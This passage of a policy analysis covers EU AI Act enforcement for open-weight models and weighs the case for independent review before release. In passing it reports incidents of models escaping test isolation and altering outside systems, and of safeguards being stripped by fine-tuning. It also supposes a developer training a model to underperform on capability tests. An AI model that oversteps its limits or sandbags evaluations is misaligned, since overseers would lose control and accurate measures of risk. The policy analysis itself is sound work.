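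The Commission could probably adopt such a test without changing the Act, since its guidelines are not binding and the underlying idea already includes a change in systemic risk. The test would have a limited effect, because many people who publish stripped models use pseudonyms and might ignore a letter from the Commission. But it would give a repository a clearer reason to remove their uploads.

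The original provider keeps its duties after someone modifies its model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that both the modifier and the original provider may have to comply. A provider that never considered how easily people could remove its safeguards may have broken Article 55. But if the provider properly assessed that risk and reasonably judged it acceptable, someone else could make a dangerous derivative without anyone having breached the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question.

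A developer can also shift responsibility by keeping its model out of the EU. If a Chinese company supplies a model to a Korean company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France, the Chinese company is normally still the model's provider. But according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, if the Chinese company has clearly excluded such use, the Korean company becomes the provider of the model as well as of the app.

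Under this rule, someone within reach of EU law has to answer for a product sold in Europe. But the Korean company would have to assess a model it did not train, perhaps without the original test results or training records. Many companies in this position would sensibly choose another model. The exclusion also does little to stop misuse, because a criminal in Europe can ignore the licence and download the weights.

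### Incidents that the developer cannot see

PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that the Commission's guidelines take their definition of the serious incidents providers must report from the Act's rules for AI systems. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

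The Code of Practice gives signatories two days to file a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the signatory learns that its model was involved, which may never happen with a downloaded copy.

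In the invented case, an attacker uses a private copy of the model to shut down a hospital's computers on 10 April. The hospital sees an intrusion but doesn't know that the attacker used AI. If police seize the attacker's computer in September and identify the model, the developer's two days to report the attack begin when somebody tells the developer about it. The report could reach the AI Office five months after the attack without the developer missing any deadline.

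OpenAI had a much easier task in July 2026, when its models attacked Hugging Face during the company's own security tests. OpenAI was running the models itself, so it could examine what they had done. It notified the EU under the AI Act, according to a story linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

A developer of open-weight models can still look for incidents. Under the Code, signatories should check sources such as police and media reports, and make it easy for users and downstream companies to contact them. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar hosted models, monitoring derivatives on public repositories and sharing warnings across the industry. If a company repeatedly blocks criminals from using a method on its hosted service, they may well be trying the same method on downloaded copies.

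These methods will miss many incidents, and they give careless developers an advantage, because a company that searches hard will find more to report than one that waits for complaints. The AI Office should therefore be wary of treating a short list of incidents as evidence that an open-weight model is safe. It could learn more by asking how the company searched for incidents.

### Enforcement since August 2026

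Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

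Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that "more than 30" received the copyright questions alone and dates the requests to 29 August. The Commission gave more than 30 as the total number of recipients, which fits Virkkunen's account, and Borak's report came out three days before Mondaq's date.

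The safety questions covered security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The monitoring questions are particularly awkward for developers of open-weight models. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work. Virkkunen told TVN24 that advanced models are becoming harder to assess and that testers need expertise and enough time.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". A company that receives a simple request about an AI system does not have to answer, according to Mondaq, but it can be fined for a misleading reply. For model providers, however, Article 101 also allows fines for failing to comply with an Article 91 request.

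The requests are a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). By early December, no formal evaluation, order to withdraw a model or fine appeared to be public. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that the AI Office has gained a lead scientific adviser, who will help with model testing. The Commission has also proposed 38 more staff for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

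Four months is too short to show that enforcement has failed. But Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. The office also faces political pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences.

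Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This deadline applies to the original DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1, which people have been copying and modifying since before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

### How far the powers reach abroad

Virkkunen confirmed to TVN24 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients. She did not name the Chinese companies, and TVN24 does not report which questions they received. It is therefore unclear whether the AI Office has asked Moonshot AI or Z.ai how it tested its models before publishing the weights.

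The Act binds any company that places models on the EU market, but it is harder to enforce abroad. A foreign provider of a model with systemic risk must appoint an EU representative. The AI Office can contact that representative, but the representative can't make the company's engineers in, for example, Beijing answer questions.

The Commission has the most influence over companies that earn money in Europe. A developer that sells hosted access to European businesses could lose those customers if it ignored an order, and the Commission might be able to collect a fine from its European assets. A developer that gives its weights away and has no staff, property or customers in the EU has much less to lose. It might still cooperate to protect its reputation or future sales, but the Commission would struggle to force it to comply.

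A foreign developer ordered to restrict its model could also comply by blocking downloads from European internet addresses. Law-abiding European companies would probably stop using the model, but an attacker could still download it through a server in another country, or could attack a European hospital from outside the EU.

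## Whether independent review before release should be required

Neither EU law nor US federal law requires developers to get outside approval before publishing a model's weights. Few prominent people in the debate over changing this want to ban open-weight models or object to testing them. The disagreement is about whether the law should require the tests and whether anyone should be able to stop a release because of the results.

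The case for a requirement has four premises:

1. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.
2. Some serious risks that people discover afterwards can't be contained.
3. Testers other than the developer can find these risks beforehand.
4. The harm avoided outweighs the cost of delay and lost openness.

All four have to hold. The first is close to certain, while the fourth depends heavily on which models the rule covers.

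### Where the main participants stand

In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, posted on 27 July 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei opposes banning open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He does not specify a tester or a time limit in the post. He had proposed third-party testing and a government power to "block or deter deployment" in an essay the previous month, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*.

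In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) also argues that open and closed models should undergo the same review. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks a review is effective only if the government bans models that fail it. He objects to the American exemption for open-weight models, and Meta's plans give him a good example. Muse Spark 1.1 is a hosted model, but in August Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the exemption, version 1.2 would not undergo government review because Meta had decided to give up control of it by publishing the weights.

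The Centre for Future Generations prefers release in tiers. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose stricter conditions for more advanced models. They think developers might eventually offer some weights only to verified users for approved purposes.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) warns that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects people to move to unsupervised channels unless they have a supervised alternative. He would put most of the controls in computer chips, but he accepts safety evaluations before release as a first filter, so his argument is mainly against restricting access.

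Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) opposes "premature restrictions" on open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the letter's signatories, including OpenAI but not Anthropic. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the letter and wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). The letter also praises rigorous evaluation, so its signatories could support some kinds of review, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". With open weights, evidence of harm in the outside world comes too late to stop the release of the model that caused it, and the letter doesn't distinguish such harm from harm demonstrated in a laboratory before release.

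Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, rejects regulation more broadly. According to The Straits Times, he said in August that a "regulatory regime" would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours of being finished. His objection applies to hosted models as much as to open-weight ones.

### Whether a release can be undone

The open letter concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

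MacCarthy inadvertently supplies the best objection to requiring independent review. He argues that attackers need a repository such as Hugging Face to get a dangerous model, or a cloud company to run it, and that an American ban could reach both. The model would then go underground, like the trade in stolen credit cards. If he is right, a mistaken release can be partly reversed, so review before release matters less.

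The people most likely to keep using a model banned after release are those the ban was meant to stop. MacCarthy compares such a ban to gun control, which works partly because somebody has to make and ship every gun, whereas copying a file takes almost no effort. Copyright infringement, another of his examples, is a closer comparison, and it remains common after many years of enforcement. A ban could greatly reduce the number of users, which is worthwhile, but it couldn't undo the release.

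### Whether defenders can contain the damage

Huang's claim about security is the main challenge to the second premise. If defenders have the same model as attackers, they can find and fix weaknesses first. Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model during the 2026 attack gives this argument some support, as Philip Rathle of the database company Neo4j points out in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*.

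Some harms are easier to contain after release than others. A software company can issue a fix within days, even if some hospitals take months to install it. Amodei worries that biology is different, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing a defence would take years. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines, as roughly the best case for defence. This is a concern about future models, not a test result. But the premise is only that some risks can't be contained, and one such risk in biology would be enough to make it true.

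Amodei also thinks that testing before release should settle whether open weights help attackers or defenders more. Testing can answer only part of that question, because it can show that a model finds flaws in hospital software but not how quickly hospitals install updates. Reviewers would also need evidence about the defences.

Defenders can benefit without a public download if the developer gives them access first, as Z.ai did with its security partners. But someone has to choose the partners, and they will probably include a large security company and leave out a small hospital in Moldova.

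The letter also argues that openness lets a broad community examine models and develop safeguards. This is true, but most of that work begins when the weights are released, so a four-week review would delay it by four weeks, while a permanent refusal would prevent it. People who value outside scrutiny therefore have much more reason to oppose refusals than short delays.

### Whether testers would find what matters

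Reviewers can miss a danger because they lack time or test for the wrong things. A model that passes review may then seem safer than it is.

Specialists in the same field can also ask different questions. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies studied specialised design tools and concluded that these could not yet produce pandemic pathogens on their own. RAND, a research organisation, studied general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert-level performance. Both found that an attacker would still need substantial expertise, but a government that read only one report would have judged the urgency very differently depending on which it read. A review team should therefore include people who have studied different routes to the same harm.

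Some critics think testing open-weight models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed them from OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. The comparison is fair but limited, because OpenAI, unlike the developer of a downloaded model, can close a customer's account or stop offering fine-tuning. A better reply is that reviewers should remove the safeguards themselves and test the model without them.

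The record of outside testing before open-weight releases is encouraging but limited. The British and American institutes published useful results on Kimi K3 three days before its weights were released, and outside reviewers persuaded OpenAI to improve its tests of gpt-oss. But there seems to be no public case in which outside testers stopped an open-weight release by finding a danger the developer had missed. This may be because few developers have given them the chance.

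Testing can itself cause harm. According to MacCarthy, a configuration error by the testing company Irregular let Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it began selling access to the model. If reviewers create more dangerous versions of a model, they will need to isolate them better than Irregular isolated Muse Spark 1.1.

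Still, a review that catches only half of the dangerous models can be worthwhile, depending on how much harm the models it catches would have done and how much the reviews cost.

### Weighing the harm against the cost

Review is worthwhile, roughly, if:

p × d × H > C

Here p is the chance that the release would cause serious harm, d is the chance that review prevents it, H is the size of the harm the release would add, and C is the cost of the delay.

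As an invented example, suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing €10 billion of harm, spread evenly over two years, and review has a 50% chance of preventing it. The expected benefit of review is €50 million. If the weights are worth €500 million a year more to their users than the next best option, a four-week delay for review costs those users about €38 million.

| Situation | Expected harm avoided | Cost of delay |
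|---|---|---|
| No comparable model is available | €50 million | €38 million |
| Existing models already make 90% of the harm possible | €5 million | €38 million |
| A foreign developer publishes an equally dangerous model three months later | About €6 million | €38 million |

The review pays for itself only in the first case. But if the possible harm were €1 trillion, as it might be in a pandemic, the expected benefit would be at least €500 million in every row. People who mainly fear online fraud and people who mainly fear engineered viruses can therefore accept the same reasoning and still disagree about whether to require review.

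### When a release adds little

The second row gives the objection that a release may add little to what is already available. This objection can be raised against MacCarthy's most alarming example. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the safeguards were gone, but not that the instructions would work or that Yoon couldn't have found them elsewhere.

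The natural response is to review only models that add something to what is already available. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. DeepSeek published a more detailed policy on 3 December (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Under this policy, DeepSeek compares each planned release with other models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

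| Level | Ability in the area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the normal safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | An internally documented safety margin below the company's red lines, as well as committee approval |

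Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that protect its hosted service. Most releases would presumably be L1 under this scheme, so only the few that could change what attackers can do would need the expensive work.

Many L1 releases could still add up to a larger risk, as under any marginal test. The policy also doesn't provide independent review. DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and it invites outside experts only when it thinks them necessary. A law could adopt the same levels and give the L2 and L3 decisions to somebody other than the developer.

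### When foreign developers ignore the rule

A European or American rule would miss many models if Chinese companies ignored it. Within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations, according to Özcan and colleagues. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites a SemiAnalysis count in which about 31 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies (3.6%) had published safety results. The count covers several years, however, and many of the models may have been too weak to need much testing.

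Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that this would require China's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would also suffer from an attack. MacCarthy suggests making compliance a condition for selling in the United States, which would also give American negotiators something to offer. DeepSeek's new policy is a sign that some Chinese developers will take precautions anyway, although outsiders can't yet check how the company applies them.

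Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should develop safer open-weight models so that it doesn't leave the field to China. Such models would help honest companies, which could choose a well-tested model over a poorly tested one, but would do little about attackers, who can pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

Gomes worries about displacement, citing a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade bans on things they want. They are weaker evidence that people would evade a short review, since most would probably wait a month for a free model rather than look for an illegal copy.

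Permanent restrictions would do much more harm, especially in poorer countries. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs. Governments elsewhere can't realistically train a frontier model, but they can adapt a small downloadable one and run it on ordinary servers. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* similarly argues that the security risks of open models are less dangerous than the government restricting development and favouring one kind of model.

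### Whether review protects the largest companies

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", claiming that it uses fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones.

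Their opponents have financial interests too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026) explains that open-weight models often run on computers owned by businesses that, unlike the largest cloud companies, don't have their own chips as an alternative to Nvidia's. Since both sides can profit from the outcome, their motives are weak evidence of who is right.

Whether review entrenches large companies depends on who pays and who tests. A full worst-case test can cost millions of dollars, which Google could easily afford but a small laboratory could not. If a public institute paid for the tests and the rule covered only models at DeepSeek's L2 or above, it would not apply to most small developers. Review would delay a small developer that did reach that level by a few weeks.

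Required review could make matters worse if it lets large hosted-model companies help decide whether a free competitor reaches the market. This could happen under US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's proposal for an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers. The regulator would give companies a significant say over safety reviews, according to The Straits Times.

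Cairncross's complaint about obsolete rules is a good reason not to write particular tests into law. A law could instead set a deadline for the review, give reviewers the right to access the weights, and define the grounds for holding a release, while letting reviewers update their methods. It should also let the developer release the model if the reviewers miss the deadline. Otherwise, slow reviewers could block a model without finding anything wrong with it.

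I think the four premises support a narrow requirement of this kind, covering only models that would match or beat the best downloadable model in a dangerous area. Reviewers should be able to extend the delay only if they identify a specific risk that nobody could contain after release. The case for reviewing every open-weight model is much weaker, because most would fall in the second row of the table.

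### Three ways to organise a review

With confidential access, evaluators receive the full weights, but the developer alone still decides whether to release them publicly. With staged release, the developer widens access step by step, for example from a hosted service to approved researchers and then to everyone. Duties on repositories would require sites such as Hugging Face to withhold or remove certain models.

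| Design | Who decides | How long it takes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential access | The developer, unless the law lets a regulator block the release | About 20 business days for a prepared team, perhaps months for a new one | Dangers nobody tests for, and developers who refuse |
| Staged release | Usually the developer, at every stage | Ten days for Kimi K3's weights, two weeks for GLM-5.3's | Modified versions, if the early stages don't include the weights |
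| Duties on repositories | The repository, under rules from a regulator | Minutes to recognise a known file, weeks if it must wait for a review | Private copies and other download sites |

Confidential access gives the best evidence because testers can modify the model before anyone else can. But the testers only advise, so a law that requires access should also give a public authority the power to act on what they find.

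Staged release burdens users less, since they can use the hosted version while testing continues. Özcan and colleagues suggest two steps before a public download. Credentialed researchers could receive the weights under security rules like those of UK Biobank, which holds sensitive medical data, and others could experiment in a "sandbox" without receiving the weights.

Sharing weights with researchers carries a risk of leaks. If 200 laboratories each have a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved applicants, but copies were circulating online within about a week. For a very dangerous model, five well-protected evaluators would be better than 200 laboratories, even though the five would notice fewer problems.

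Repositories must work at a much larger scale. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Testing each one automatically for an hour, on one chip rented at $3 an hour, would cost about $6 million. A light check of every model is therefore affordable, but a worst-case test of every model is infeasible. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face already uses a tool called Guardian to scan for security problems such as backdoors. A file that passes this scan can still contain a model that is very good at designing cyberattacks.

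### A strong model below the compute threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold, and it becomes the best downloadable model at cyberattacks.

Confidential access for evaluators works if the duty to seek review depends on a model's ability in each area of risk, but fails if it depends on compute, because the company may never contact an evaluator. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that DeepSeek compares models by area because a model that trails the leaders in broad rankings can still have a worrying ability in a particular task. The company would need to run cyber tests to find out whether the duty applied, but these cost far less than a full review.

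Staged release works well here because outsiders can test the model once the company offers a hosted version, even if they don't know how much compute went into it. But they would have to work quickly and persuade someone to delay releasing the weights.

A repository could run a basic test of cyber capabilities on any large new model and hold the upload if the score was unusually high. That would catch a developer that had honestly misjudged its model. A dishonest developer could train the model to do badly on a known test, so the repository would have to keep the questions private and change them often.

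### A developer with no EU presence

If a company has no staff, assets or customers in Europe, the EU can do little to make it give evaluators access to its model or release it in stages. The company might still choose a staged release, as Moonshot and Z.ai did without an EU order.

Duties on repositories have the clearest advantage in this case. The EU could require any repository that serves European users to withhold a high-risk model until its developer shows evidence of an independent review. The developer could still put the files on its own website or a foreign repository, but it would lose the convenience and publicity of the main repository. Many developers publish weights to attract users, so that loss might persuade them to cooperate.

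A review requirement would have to apply before a model is publicly available for download. It should also apply to European and American developers on the same terms as Chinese ones, or China could reasonably treat it as a trade barrier.

### A dangerous derivative of a harmless model

Suppose the original model is harmless, and reviewers correctly pass it. Six months later, someone trains it on stolen laboratory records and publishes a version that gives useful help with a biological weapon.

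Confidential access to the original model would help only if the reviewers had tried similar training on it. They could test how easily the model learns biology from ordinary scientific papers, but not from records they had never seen. Staged release would not help, because the original developer's stages ended months ago and the person who made the derivative has no reason to add any.

A repository is the only one of the three that might see the derivative before the public. It could require uploaders to name the model they started from, and it could check their answer by comparing the weights. It could also test the new version in areas where its training might have made it more dangerous. No repository could test every adaptation thoroughly, so it would have to concentrate on large models, models with suspicious descriptions, and uploads that suddenly become popular.

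Someone who makes the derivative for private use never uploads it, so a repository could not review it. Controls on the training data could help more than another review of the original model, because the dangerous derivative could not be made without the stolen records. Laboratories that hold such records can protect them now, whatever lawmakers decide about open weights.
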